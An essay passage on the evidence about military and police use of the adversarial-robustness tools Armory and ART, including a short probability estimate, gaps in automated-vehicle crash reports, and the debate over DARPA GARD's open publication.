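Armies and police forces seldom publish what is inside their systems, and anyone can download Armory or ART without giving a reason. The absence of a documented case is therefore weak evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that a certain agency uses one of these tools, and a 10% chance that such use would become public. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of use is

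(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%

The search has lowered it by three percentage points, a change that doesn't justify an author's reassurance or confirm a critic's suspicion.

Crash reports can omit details even when they are compulsory. In 512 crashes of driverless and supervised automated vehicles, the operator named a police agency on the federal form, but Jang found that at least 237 of the written descriptions didn't mention the police. A description could also omit a defaced sign, so crash records can't rule out attacks on cars either.

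It is even harder to know what would have happened if researchers had not published their work. Draper defended GARD's openness by comparing it to cryptography, which has improved because outsiders have tried to break its systems. If he is right, open publication gave the Pentagon better defences than it would have developed in secret. Authors who accept that argument can't also say that armies would have had the same methods without open publication.

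ART offers a small piece of evidence. The library existed before GARD paid anyone to improve it, so open work at least saved the programme from starting from nothing. DARPA could have afforded to commission a replacement, perhaps with only a short delay, but most of the university groups that now use the library to test their defences could not.
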